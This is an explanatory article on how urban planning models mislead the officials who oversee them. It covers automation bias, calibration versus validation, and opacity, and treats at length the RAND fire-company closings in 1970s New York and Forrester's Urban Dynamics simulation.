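# How planning models and AI advisers mislead the people who oversee them

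## What do planning models do, and who is supposed to check them?

City governments use computer models to help decide where to put roads, houses and public services. A planner enters data, such as how many people live in each district and where they work, and adds assumptions about how people behave. The model then produces a forecast, score, ranking or recommendation. It is a decision-support model as long as a person or an elected body keeps the formal power to decide.

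Planning models grew out of North American transport studies in the 1950s, when the US government was paying for a huge highway programme. Batty recalls in *Models in planning* (2001) that planners of the time liked to say "traffic is a function of land use". Modellers who had begun with traffic therefore went on to predict where homes and jobs would go. By "model" they meant a simplification of reality. A model is usable because it leaves things out, so somebody has to ask whether the missing parts matter for the decision in hand. That job falls to overseers, meaning anyone whose task is to check the advice before or after a government acts on it, including planning officers, elected committees, inspectors, auditors and courts.

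### Kinds of model

Planning models come in at least five forms, and real systems often mix them.

- A simulation imitates the workings of a city or a service. Ira Lowry's 1964 model of Pittsburgh placed households and shops around workplaces according to distance.
- A forecast puts a number on something in the future, such as how many cars will leave a new housing estate between eight and nine in the morning.
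- A siting or allocation formula works out where to place a service or where to withdraw it. New York used models of this kind in the 1970s when it chose fire companies to close. The formula needs a target that a computer can calculate, which usually means a proxy measure: a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome that matters, such as response time for lives saved.
- A risk score ranks people or places by the chance that something will go wrong. Atlanta's fire department worked with researchers in the 2010s on a system called Firebird, which scored commercial buildings so that inspectors could start with the likeliest fires.
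- An AI-drafted assessment does part of the planning officer's own reading and writing. PlanAssist, which Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, present as a tool for routine checks on householder applications, does some of the work that goes into one.

### From the traffic count to the vote

Suppose a developer wants to build 200 homes beside a busy junction in an English town. The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. The developer's consultant looks up traffic counts from seemingly comparable estates and finds that an average of 0.42 cars per home leave in the busiest morning hour, with estates varying from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying by 200 gives a forecast of 84 cars, with a range of 60 to 120. The junction has room for about 100 more, enough for the central forecast but not for the top of the range. The council's decision could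 depend heavily on whether councillors are told the range as well as the central forecast.

The consultant has also made choices that the number 84 does not show: which estates count as comparable, whether residents will take the bus, and how much traffic to allow for other schemes nearby. Perhaps someone suggested a second access road early on and the developer rejected it because of the cost. The advice then gets shorter at each desk, typically roughly like this.

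| Overseer | What arrives | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| The council's highway specialist | The consultant's full report, with appendices | The second access road; any trial runs with other comparison estates |
| The planning officer | The specialist's reply of "no objection", and the report's summary | The range of 60 to 120; the reasons for choosing those estates |
| The committee of councillors | A paragraph in the officer's report: the junction can take the traffic | Any sign that 84 was an estimate; doubts that the specialist raised and settled in private |
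| An inspector, if the developer appeals | Evidence from both sides, sometimes with expert witnesses | Much less, if somebody pays to dig it out |
| A court, if an objector sues | The officer's report and whatever else the members heard | The quality of the forecast, which is mostly outside the court's question |

Everyone in this sequence may have acted properly. The officer has to weigh traffic against housing need, design, drainage and the neighbours' objections, and English law treats the choice of how much to include as part of the officer's expertise, as Estates Gazette's *Thurston Parish Council v Mid Suffolk District Council* records. Councillors can still vote against the recommendation. An override is an overseer's departure from what a system recommended, and either the officer or the committee can make one. But a committee that sees only the words "can take the traffic" has little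 to base an override on.

The courts provide only a narrow check on misleading advice. Under the test in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council* (Court of Appeal, 2017), judges read officers' reports "with reasonable benevolence" and normally assume that members who followed a recommendation relied on the advice in it. They will find a decision unlawful because of that advice only if the officer materially misled the members, nobody corrected the error before the vote, and the decision would or might have been different without it. An innocent mistake of fact can be enough, but a merely shaky forecast probably isn't, because Parliament left it to the planning judgment of councillors and inspectors to decide how much weight a forecast deserves.

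Successful court challenges to planning permission often rest on a warning that someone had already given, so challengers have much less evidence to use when nobody has spotted a weak forecast. In 2026 the High Court quashed Enfield council's permission for a Tottenham Hotspur training academy at Whitewebbs Park. The scheme was said to increase biodiversity by 33 per cent, a type of figure that English developers calculate with an official habitat-scoring formula. According to Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield*, the council's own ecologist disagreed with the claim, and the court found that this disagreement had been concealed from the committee. In York, a parish council wrote to the city to point out errors in an officer's report on a proposed care home. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court quashes planning permission for care home over error in officer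 report*, the court later quashed that permission because of how the report treated the need for care-home places.

Inspectors are the overseers best equipped to test a forecast, but they normally examine one only after a committee has refused permission, because in England only the applicant can appeal. If a committee relies on a bad forecast and grants permission, an inspector usually won't see it.

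### Automation bias, performativity and weak validation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants, and to discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a checking tool does not flag that a site floods, so the officer never opens the flood map. In a commission error, the overseer follows the system's wrong advice. For example, the officer refuses an extension because the tool wrongly placed the house in a conservation area.

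People can also go wrong by trusting a machine too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment, often after seeing the machine err. Selective adherence means following machine advice only when it fits what one already believes. An official who does this can seem sceptical in one decision and credulous in another, so the pattern shows up only across many decisions.

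Performativity is the effect of a model's use on the thing it describes. Suppose a model predicts that traffic on the edge of town will double. The council builds a bigger road, developers put houses along it, and traffic doubles. The prediction came true partly because the council acted on it, but an auditor who compares the forecast with the later traffic count will find a good match. Acting on a prediction can also make it false, as when a warning of gridlock keeps enough drivers at home to prevent it. Comparing the forecast with the outcome is an overseer's most natural check, but in both cases it misrepresents how good the model was.

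Weak validation is easiest to explain by way of calibration, which people often take for validation. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces data already in hand. A simple traffic model might assume that trips between two districts rise with the number of homes in one and jobs in the other, and fall with the distance between them:

trips = k × homes × jobs ÷ distance^b

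Nobody knows k or b in advance, so the analyst calibrates the formula by trying values until it roughly matches last year's travel survey. Calibration shows that the formula can fit the past, but several rival formulas may also fit it and predict different futures. Validation means testing whether the model is accurate enough for a stated use, on data or outcomes that did not shape it. The analyst would fix k and b, predict travel in a later year or a different town, and compare the prediction with what happened. The stated use matters as much as the fresh data, because an error of 15 per cent might be tolerable in a regional total but ruinous at a single junction. Similarly, a model that predicts fire engines' response times well has not been tested on lives saved. Validation is weak when the only test is the calibration itself, or when the model was tested for an easier job than the one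 the council has in mind.

Early city models show how calibrating a model could be confused with testing it. Their builders, as Batty describes it, calibrated a model to reproduce the existing city and then used it to make a single prediction of the city's future state. Britton Harris, summing up a 1967 meeting of model-builders in the Highway Research Board's *Urban Development Models* (1968), thought calibration was probably the largest influence on how long the programming took, and reported that one model took three days to conceive and two years to put into operation. Data were the worst obstacle. EMPIRIC, a model that worked from changes between two dates, needed small-area employment figures for 1950 before its builders could finish calibrating it. Because calibration used the data from both dates, a test on fresh data would have needed a third date.

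### Opacity

An overseer who suspects any of this has to be able to look inside the model. A model is opaque when the overseer can't find out how it produced an output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores, and they also apply to planning models. The first is secrecy, where a firm or government doesn't disclose how the model works. The second is lack of expertise, where the workings are open but the overseer can't read them. The third is complexity, which Burrell attributes to the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

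The difference matters in practice because publishing the code ends secrecy but doesn't help a councillor who cannot read code. Hiring an expert helps the councillor, but may not help much with a machine-learning system whose builders cannot say why it gave a particular answer. The models of the 1960s were opaque mostly because outsiders lacked expertise and plain documentation. According to Batty, many were unintelligible to anyone but their developers, which implies that the developers could follow them.

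Developers may also be poor judges of how opaque their work is. *Equip the warrior instead of manning the equipment* (te Brömmelstroet, 2010) surveyed 124 Dutch practitioners about computer tools for joint land-use and transport planning. Almost two-thirds called lack of transparency a big problem, more than said the same of price, calculation time or any other technical issue. The developers among them thought it far less of a problem. The developers' main explanation for why planners did not use the tools was that planners had not heard of them.

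### Misled, or looking for cover

A model misleads an overseer when it leaves them believing more than the evidence supports. The output can still be correct. A councillor who treats a forecast of 84 cars as certain has been misled even if exactly 84 cars turn up, because the evidence supported only a range of 60 to 120. Nobody needs to have lied. The error also need not have affected the outcome of the vote, which is where this definition differs from the test in *Mansell*.

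Some officials cite a model they know is weak because it supports a decision they have already made and gives them something to blame. One of te Brömmelstroet's respondents complained of tools serving as "weapons in fact-fighting battles instead of for joint fact-finding", and the survey found broad agreement that this happened. From outside, these officials look the same as officials who have been misled, since both vote with the model and quote its numbers. Clearer error ranges would help those who have been misled, but a rule that made the reasons for decisions public would work better against those who already know about the errors.

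Selective adherence falls between the two. An official who accepts a forecast because it suits a scheme they favour may sincerely believe the forecast.

### The implementation gap

For much of the past sixty years, the standard complaint has been that planners make too little use of computer models. Researchers call this the implementation gap. Geertman (2017), in *PSS*, defines it as a mismatch between supply and demand, in which potentially valuable planning support systems keep multiplying but planners hesitate to buy, install or apply them. "Planning support system" is a loose term that covers most of the models described here, along with mapping tools. Batty counted only two serious practical modelling efforts from the 1950s and 1960s still going worldwide at the turn of the century.

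In the Dutch survey, only 12 per cent of the experienced respondents said that anyone had used the tools during planning workshops. Consultants usually ran them, often in a back office. Respondents thought the tools gave too little help in coming up with strategies but were adequate for evaluating existing ones, and 60 per cent said the tools had played a supporting role in their projects. The respondents were volunteers in one country describing one family of tools in 2007, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a planner can ignore a model while drawing up a plan and still rely on its numbers to defend the plan later. If a consultant ran the model in a back office, the planner relies on it without having seen it work.

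*Urban Chatter* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative AI systems like ChatGPT could help close the implementation gap by making planning tools easier to communicate and more acceptable to users, provided that planners address privacy and bias. So far the gap seems to persist. *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI*, a 2026 collection for practitioners from Gebiedsontwikkeling.nu, finds that AI can already do more than planners routinely use it for, and attributes this partly to a lack of capacity to verify its output. If that is right, some of the hesitation is prudent. Making a tool more pleasant to use would close the gap, but it would also increase the risk of automation bias if the tool's output remained as hard to check.

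Given this history, anyone who claims that an official trusted a model too much has to prove it in each case. They have to show that the official relied on the output, that the evidence available at the time warranted less confidence, and that the official did not know this. Minutes, memos and testimony can sometimes settle the first and third points. Settling the second requires finding out how the model's builders tested it.

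## How did New York come to close fire companies on a model's advice?

The best-known accusation that officials trusted a planning model too much comes from New York. In the 1970s the city closed fire companies in some of its busiest districts while fires were emptying whole blocks of the South Bronx. A company is a crew and its vehicle, either an engine, which puts water on the fire, or a ladder truck, whose crew gets people out and ventilates the building. Critics blame models from the New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation known for military analysis. The modellers consider the same work one of their field's successes.

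### The fire project

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. Some companies were going out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. These figures come from *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), which is partly an insider's history because Kolesar worked on the RAND project. Mayor John Lindsay, who had won office promising reform, brought in RAND without first consulting the agencies it would study. Some officials took RAND's analysts for spies from City Hall, but the fire chief, John O'Hagan, saw them as allies for an agenda he already had.

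The fire project ran from January 1968 until the institute closed in September 1975. It cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than a single fire company did. The researchers started with the dispatching system, which still used telegraph bells, but soon persuaded the department that the number and location of companies mattered more. They slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning punch-card records that nobody had analysed.

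Their first big product was a simulation. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes a program for comparing ways of locating and dispatching fire companies. Testing them on the real city would have been expensive or dangerous.

Two simpler models followed. The allocation model divided companies among regions. A manager had to choose how far it should favor equal travel times across regions over the lowest average travel time for the whole city. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) warned that the model could not evaluate specific locations in detail. The firehouse siting model did that by estimating the response time to each street alarm box from any given set of firehouses. Green and Kolesar call it the simplest and most influential of the project's models. But the team developed it only in 1975, so it played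 no part in the first closings, in 1972.

### The square-root law

Much of this work relied on one short formula. According to Green and Kolesar, Kolesar had spent many days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and wondered aloud why there was no general law of fire protection. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately answered that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies. Working this out and testing it took months. *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) presented the result.

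The reasoning is easy to follow. Spread n companies evenly over a region of area A, and each has a patch of area A ÷ n to cover. A patch with four times the area is only twice as wide, so the distance from the firehouse to a typical fire grows with the square root of the patch's area:

average distance = k × √(A ÷ n)

The constant k depends on the street pattern and on how regularly the firehouses are spaced. A company that is already at a fire can't answer the next alarm, so if b companies are busy on average, the formula becomes:

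average distance = k × √(A ÷ (n − b))

Closing one of a region's 16 companies raises the average distance by a factor of √(16 ÷ 15), or 3.3 per cent, if all of them are normally free. If eight are always busy, the closure leaves seven free companies instead of eight, and the distance rises by a factor of √(8 ÷ 7), or 6.9 per cent. The second case resembles the Bronx at eight o'clock on a summer evening, when about half the companies were unavailable, according to a 1974 RAND report. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, who appears to be the chief's daughter, quotes the report in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, her long rebuttal of the project's critics.

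The formula also explains how an analyst trying to do the least harm could close companies where there were the most fires. A second region of the same size might have only four companies, all free. Closing one would raise the average distance there by 15.5 per cent, and that distance is already longer than in the 16-company region. If all 16 companies are free, closing one of them adds less to the city's total travel than closing one of the four, unless the 16-company region has more than about nine times as many alarms. If eight of the 16 are busy, the threshold drops to about three times as many. An analyst who underestimated how busy the crowded districts were would therefore have closed too many companies in them.

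### Busy companies and stopwatches

RAND accounted for busy companies. Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) subtracts them, using the alarm rate and the time each alarm takes, and states that recent changes in New York were based partly on this analysis. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, include the subtraction when they set out RAND's formula, but they object to the numbers used in it. According to Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, RAND assumed that the off-peak alarm rate was 40 per cent of the peak rate and that two engines went to each alarm when the standard was still three. If so, the second assumption would have overstated how many companies were available.

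Applying the law to the average number of free companies also underestimates the average distance. Suppose a region has 12 companies free half the time and four free the other half, an average of eight. The true average distance is nearly 12 per cent longer than the law gives for eight, and longer still if more alarms come in when only four are free. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978), in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, acknowledged that the law could not hold exactly for this reason. To check how far off it was, they ran the Bronx simulation seven times, with about 3,500 alarms in each run. For ladder companies in the south Bronx, distance fell with the 0.622 power of the number available, rather than the 0.5 power in the law. They judged that close enough. With the 0.622 power, the 6.9 per cent increase in the example above would be 8.7 per cent.

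This was a test of one model against another. The three authors treated it as established that the simulation represented reality adequately, and said it had passed a test of "face" validity, which roughly means that it looked right. They had a good reason not to experiment in the field, because a proper experiment would have meant varying the number of companies in a district and perhaps leaving it with too few. Kolesar and Blum also used some empirical measurements.

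The travel times came from more than 2,000 runs that crews timed with stopwatches in the summer of 1971, as Kolesar, Walker and Hausner report in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*. Thirteen ladder companies and two battalion chiefs' cars took part. No engines did, because none had an odometer that read in tenths of a mile. The researchers picked only moderately busy companies, to avoid burdening the busiest. They also counted only runs that began at the firehouse, which excluded runs by companies going straight from one fire to the next on a busy night.

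The Wallaces make the sample sound worse than it was. They say 11 of the 15 units were in Lower Manhattan and none were in the Bronx, but Kolesar and colleagues list nine in Manhattan and two in the Bronx. The average speed was 18.3 miles an hour, close to the 20 that the Wallaces say RAND had assumed before it had data. Speeds in the morning rush hour were about a fifth lower. Wolfe says GPS data have since confirmed the response-time study.

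For runs of up to 0.88 miles, the best-fitting formula gave the travel time in minutes as 2.88 times the square root of the distance in miles. By that formula, a half-mile run takes about two minutes, and making it 6.9 per cent longer adds about four seconds. Anyone who judged a fire company's closing by the change in average travel time would therefore conclude that it hardly mattered.

### What response time left out

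The project used response time as its main proxy for lives and buildings saved. Carter and Ignall discussed this substitution openly in 1970, describing it as the use of "internal" measures of performance in place of "global" ones. They treated loss of life as an important but rare event, and rare events are hard to compare across simulation runs. Joe Flood, a journalist who wrote a book about the fires, calls the choice RAND's first mistake. In *Why the Bronx burned* (2010), he describes response time as a mediocre measure of firefighting that was easy to quantify.

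RAND measured only the travel time from the firehouse to the alarm box. A dispatcher first had to send a crew, and the 1974 report that Wolfe quotes admitted that this could take five minutes or more on peak evenings. After reaching the box, the crew still had to find the fire and get water on it. Wallace and Wallace put that stage at two to ten minutes, and longer in crowded tenements than in single-family houses. Four seconds of travel is small compared with these delays, which can be read as a defence of the closings or as a sign that RAND was measuring the wrong thing.

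The average distance in the square-root formula is for the first company to arrive, although by 1974, according to Wolfe, the department was also considering whether a second ladder company would be available. Ignall and colleagues found that in the Bronx simulation, the chance that two ladders went to an alarm was roughly the square of the fraction of time a ladder was free, so if ladders were free half the time, only about a quarter of alarms would get two. A district can therefore have a respectable average distance for the first company and still send one exhausted crew to a fire that needs several.

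People inside the project worried about the proxy. The Wallaces describe an undated memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing damage with distance in the department's own fire records. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) later made a similar comparison, using 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. In buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires already serious when a company arrived typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile the company travelled.

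That is a weak effect, so a closing that adds a few hundred feet to a run would make little difference. But the comparison is between near and distant firehouses, and the data come from before the closings, when the city had more companies. It is therefore of little use for judging what happens when a crew is held up at one fire while a second one grows. The Wallaces list such domino effects among the measures of fire service that RAND set aside. According to the fire officers' union, the UFOA, the department used average response times again in 2011 when it listed 20 companies for closing.

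### The closings of 1972 and after

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In districts with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were likely to be minor, a policy called "adaptive response". *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) put the savings at over $5 million a year and reported that the changes had reduced workloads. Flood counts 13 closings and seven openings, apparently treating each move as both a closing and an opening.

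Sending fewer companies to rubbish fires offset the closures in the formula. If seven companies are busy where eight were before, a region cut from 16 companies to 15 still has eight free, so the formula shows no loss. But sending fewer companies also means that some serious fires get a smaller first response.

Later cuts came out of New York's fiscal crisis, and they followed a different course. Most of the detail below is from Wolfe.

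| Date | What the city did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Disbanded six companies, moved seven | Budget pressure growing; alarms slightly down |
| Late 1974 | Closed eight companies | The mayor had announced twelve; O'Hagan bargained him down |
| July 1975 | Closed 21 companies and laid off 1,600 firefighters | 14 reopened in two days, when state money arrived, and the rest two weeks later |
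| November 1975 | Closed seven companies | The crisis continued |

By Green and Kolesar's count, the crisis had led New York to close 24 company locations and permanently disband ten companies by 1978. They say that the models identified the changes likely to do least harm to fire protection, and that other considerations, "some overtly political", also influenced the decisions.

Firefighters' unions and affected neighbourhoods challenged the closings in court. Green and Kolesar report that the strong analytic basis of the decisions helped to defeat the lawsuits. Wolfe is on the same side of the argument but gives a more qualified account of the two main federal cases. The judges let both cases continue but refused to halt the closings while the plaintiffs tried to prove that the city had acted from racial motives. The plaintiffs later dropped both cases, so there was no final ruling on that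 claim.

### The critics and the replies

The Wallaces obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and have campaigned against them ever since. Their first technical objection is that RAND sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes and then evened out response times within each class. An area with faster responses than its class average lost companies until it matched the average. These were mostly areas where earlier fire chiefs had concentrated companies because there were so many fires. The Wallaces also thought the classes were too crude to be useful. RAND grouped Greenwich Village, for instance, with "valuable commercial" property.

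The Wallaces also charge that the models gave scientific cover to "planned shrinkage", the withdrawal of services from poor, mostly black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods so that people would leave. They point out that RAND sent fire data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the adviser who in 1970 urged President Nixon to treat race with "benign neglect". Roger Starr, the city's housing chief, argued publicly for planned shrinkage in 1976, but that was more than three years after the first closings, so the Wallaces have to assume the earlier cuts were the same policy without the name. Fullilove (2023), in *Escaping the Catastrophic Logic of Separation*, accepts their account and treats doubts about it as a way of avoiding the subject.

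The Wallaces took the dispute to the modellers' own journal with *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), which questioned the competence and professional responsibility of the RAND team. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complained that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in response to a paper that barely mentioned New York. Green and Kolesar later mentioned the critics in one sentence, listing them among "left-leaning commentators" who saw the researchers as Dr Strangeloves. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, asked what had given the project its high impact and whether other projects could copy it. Modellers largely take impact to mean that somebody used the model, whereas the Wallaces were asking what happened to the people who lived near the closed firehouses.

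Flood gives O'Hagan the main role. He writes that the chief wanted promotion, had grudges against the unions, and reran or "fudged" the models until they suited him. Wolfe, who quotes this account at length in order to attack it, answers that rerunning a simulation with different settings is how people use simulations, and that Flood cites no internal document showing how the department chose even one company to close. She seems to be right that he cites none, and this weakens his account of the chief's motives a good deal.

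She also points out that the Bronx lost less in November 1972 than Flood implies. One of its backup companies moved elsewhere in the borough to form a new engine company, another became a ladder company at the same address, and a squad from Manhattan became an additional Bronx ladder company. The clearer losses came in 1974, when the city closed three Bronx backup companies.

The two sides come closest to arguing about the same evidence when they discuss those backup companies, or "second sections". In 1967 the department put a new Engine 85 in the same firehouse as the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve its load. A year later they were the busiest and second-busiest engines in the city. RAND attributed this to the dispatching rule, saying that it sent up to three engines if they were free, so the extra engine mostly went along to rubbish fires and false alarms. Flood replies that Engine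 85 fought real fires too, and that after the city removed the second sections, their former partners went to many more fires. Wolfe objects that Flood's count treats a dustbin fire the same as a tenement fire. The objection is fair, but workload still matters to a tired crew, and average response time doesn't measure it.

### What burned the Bronx

Fires began to increase well before the closings. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, when the city was still adding companies, and the Wallaces themselves date the "contagion" of building fires to that year. According to Wolfe's figures from the department's annual reports, building fires in the Bronx rose 28 per cent between 1969 and 1976, from 10,937 to 13,996, compared with 20 per cent in the city as a whole. The Bronx total then fell to 10,054 in 1978. The closings can't have started the increase, but they may have made it worse. The later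 fall doesn't show that they were harmless, because by then the department had rehired most of its laid-off firefighters and the South Bronx had fewer buildings left to burn.

Fire deaths did not simply rise as the department shrank. They peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department was at its largest, and were down to 245 in 1975, after deep cuts. The Wallaces projected 340 deaths for 1976, and there were 289. But the Bronx lost about 300,000 residents over the decade, so fewer people were at risk.

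Arson is the main rival explanation for the fires. Bench Ansfield's book *Born in Flames* (2025) argues that landlords had buildings burned to collect the insurance. Flood puts arson at under 7 per cent of fires even in the late 1970s. Wolfe cites a fire chief's 1977 estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires, or as many as 20,000 a year, were deliberate. The estimates differ mostly because of fires that nobody investigated. Fire marshals confirmed 3,600 to 4,600 arsons a year, which is 7 to 9 per cent of the building fires in 1977. The chief was guessing how many they would have found if they had investigated every fire.

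Officials recognized the insurance motive at the time. By early 1973, the city had a scheme to put liens on landlords' insurance payouts after an arson. Wallace and Wallace agree that landlords burned buildings, and they fault RAND for blaming poor tenants instead. But they regard proven arson as a small share of the fires, and put more weight on overcrowding and on landlords who abandoned their buildings.

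These causes can act together. A fire that a landlord pays for destroys more of the building if the second ladder truck comes late. A fire in an abandoned building can spread to an occupied one next door, and in 1975 about 70 per cent of the Bronx's building fires were in at least partly occupied buildings. Citywide totals aren't enough to estimate how much the closings contributed. Researchers would need to compare blocks that lost a company with similar blocks that didn't, holding the level of arson constant.

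### Model, inputs and money

Budget politics decided how many companies closed during the fiscal crisis. In July 1975 the city closed 21 companies and reopened 14 of them two days later, a decision that was not based on any model's output. Politics also decided which advice the city didn't use. The RAND team had found that the same number of companies was on duty around the clock, although fires peaked sharply in the evening. It proposed ways to match the number on duty to the number of fires, which would have helped the busiest districts most, but the firefighters' union defeated every version.

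The models had more influence on which companies closed, and there the choice of inputs mattered more than the mathematics. The square-root law was a decent approximation. It pointed towards closures in crowded districts because RAND, with the department's agreement, had measured success by response time, and because someone chose to even out response times within hazard classes. Similar mathematics could have protected some of the companies the city closed if the target had been based on fire damage or workload.

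The models probably didn't fool O'Hagan's department. Homer Bishop, the chief who worked with RAND, oversaw the collection of the travel-time data and received Ignall's memo about the value of a minute. People further from the work were easier to mislead. According to the Wallaces, the department and RAND won over local politicians, including Percy Sutton, the Manhattan borough president, partly by "proving" that response times would not rise significantly. That was probably true by RAND's formulas. But it would have misled any politician who took it to mean that constituents would be as safe as before, because nobody had yet measured how response time related to damage or deaths. The fire records that RAND eventually used to study damage ran only to 1970, so the department had them before it closed the first company.

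## Why did the large city simulations of the 1960s and 1970s persuade people?

New York's fire models dealt with one service, but other modellers of the period tried to simulate whole cities so that officials could test a housing or renewal policy on a computer before paying for it. Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) became the most famous of these simulations, largely because it concluded that building low-cost housing makes a city poorer and clearing slums revives it. Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had managed the development of an early computer for air defence. He began studying cities in 1968, when John Collins, who had just stepped down as mayor of Boston, moved into the office next door.

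### Forrester's city

The model has nine stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time. Three are for new, mature and declining businesses, and three are for premium, worker and "underemployed" housing. The other three are for managers and professionals, labour, and the underemployed, who include the jobless and people in unskilled work. Twenty-two flows change these stocks as firms open, age and close, houses decline from one class to the next, and people arrive, leave, have children and change class. *A Systemic Shift*, a study of Forrester's diagrams, points out that workers could become managers but no manager could move down a class.

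The simulation starts with mostly empty land and runs for 250 years. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971) describes the city growing for the first century, until it fills its boundaries. The city begins to stagnate around year 150.

Three feedback loops produce this history. The first concerns land. Alfeld, who ran MIT's urban programme from 1970 to 1975, explains in his memoir *Urban dynamics* that construction speeds up while each new building encourages the next investor, then slows as the good sites run out. Once the land is full, an old building has to be demolished before a new one can be built. In the second loop, business premises hold fewer jobs as they age, while houses hold more people and poorer ones, so an ageing city loses jobs as it gains people who need them.

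The third loop, migration, matters most for the housing result. In simplified form:

arrivals of underemployed people = normal rate × (labour + underemployed) × A

A = housing × jobs × public spending × upward mobility × housing programme

A is the city's attractiveness, which migrants perceive only after a delay. Each of its factors equals 1 in normal conditions. In an invented example, more homes become available and the housing factor rises to 1.3. Underemployed people then arrive 30 per cent faster, and they keep coming until something else gets worse. If competition for work pushes the jobs factor down to 0.77, A is back at about 1. The city now has more housing, worse job prospects and more poor people. Forrester's group called this the theory of relative attractiveness, which held that no place can stay more attractive than the others for long if people are free to move.

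### How low-cost housing fails in the model

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) lists four programmes he tested on the model: jobs for the unemployed, training, federal aid to the city, and low-cost housing. He rated them all between neutral and highly detrimental. In the test of federal aid, as The Harvard Crimson reported, better schooling helped some people move up, but newcomers cancelled the gain. After 50 years, the simulated city had 8 per cent more underemployed people, the number of underemployed people per available job was 9 per cent higher, and local taxes had risen despite the subsidy.

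Low-cost housing had the worst results because it works through all three loops. It takes up land that a business could have used. It also draws in people who need jobs, and the equations include two factors for this, one for the extra homes and another for the existence of a housing programme. The newcomers need public services, so taxes rise, which discourages managers and employers. As the area gets poorer, Forrester argued, pressure grows for still more low-cost housing.

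In the model, demolition reverses the same process. A summary by the Society of Actuaries (1971) reported that clearing slum housing gave the model city more new and mature businesses and more homes for people in full employment. Forcing new firms to open, or old ones to close, had little net effect.

### The assumptions behind the result

Forrester's model covered only the city, which he placed in what he called a "limitless environment". Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, notes that this left out the growth of suburbs. The model counts people only while they live in the city, so if the city clears a slum and 1,000 families go elsewhere, the model records a gain for the city and nothing for the families or the town that takes them in. It also cannot represent a suburb drawing away the city's employers and taxpayers, which is an obvious rival explanation for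 decline.

Forrester wrote that a programme for improving a city can succeed only if it eventually raises the average quality of life in the whole country. By that standard the model could not have shown that slum clearance works, because it leaves out the rest of the country. Alfeld, who remained a believer, similarly conceded in 1995 that revival depended on cities taking in poor people, giving them skills and sending them elsewhere, and he thought late twentieth-century America had nowhere left to send them.

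Forrester's model puts all the housing of the poor in one stock, so a sound new subsidised flat counts the same as a collapsing tenement. Only this stock is ever demolished, normally at 2 per cent a year. That rate follows from a 50-year lifespan, for which Forrester gave no source. He judged each policy mainly by the city's economic health, so a city that became richer because its poor had left would do well.

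An early test supported only half of Forrester's conclusion. Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, started from Forrester's model and built a model of the New York housing market, using city data on the housing stock, rents, running costs and returns on capital. In his model, restricting construction and clearing slums drove poor people out because they could no longer find adequate housing. But these policies had little effect on the number of jobs or on upward mobility, the benefits that were supposed to justify that harm. The test covered only one city and relied on another model, but it used real data, which Forrester had not done.

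According to Wood, no empirical evidence went into building the model, and Collins had the job of judging whether it was accurate. Forrester defended this approach by arguing that people already have enough information about how cities work, but go wrong in predicting how the known parts will interact. He believed a computer could reliably work out those interactions from the assumptions people gave it.

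That argument is reasonable about the direction of the effect, since most people would agree that available housing attracts migrants. But the result depends on how strongly it attracts them. If new homes bring in a few extra families, residents may be better off on balance, but if they bring in thousands, the homes may do more harm than good. Forrester's equations needed a number for the strength of this effect, which experience of running a city doesn't supply.

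The experience also came from a narrow group. Besides Collins, Forrester consulted real-estate developers and businessmen who had helped rebuild downtown Boston. Wood reports that they had a low opinion of the federal War on Poverty and believed it held back growth. Forrester called the model's behaviour "counterintuitive", but it can't have surprised them much. *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, remarked that readers who favoured laissez-faire should not find the conclusions surprising.

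### What the model changed

Some of the influence of Forrester's city model is on record. In February 1969 Moynihan, Nixon's adviser on cities, wrote to Forrester to praise the work and invite him to talk to his staff, then passed the work around the White House. *Fortune* covered Forrester's book that autumn, and in October 1970 he testified to a House subcommittee on urban growth. *Reason* reprinted the resulting article, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, and told readers that the article was not based on libertarian values.

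Wood suspects that Moynihan cared more about Forrester's conclusions than about how he had reached them, because the administration was looking for ways to discredit the previous government's social programmes. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the model helped officials justify a policy they already wanted. Wood does not name any federal programme that was cut because of the model.

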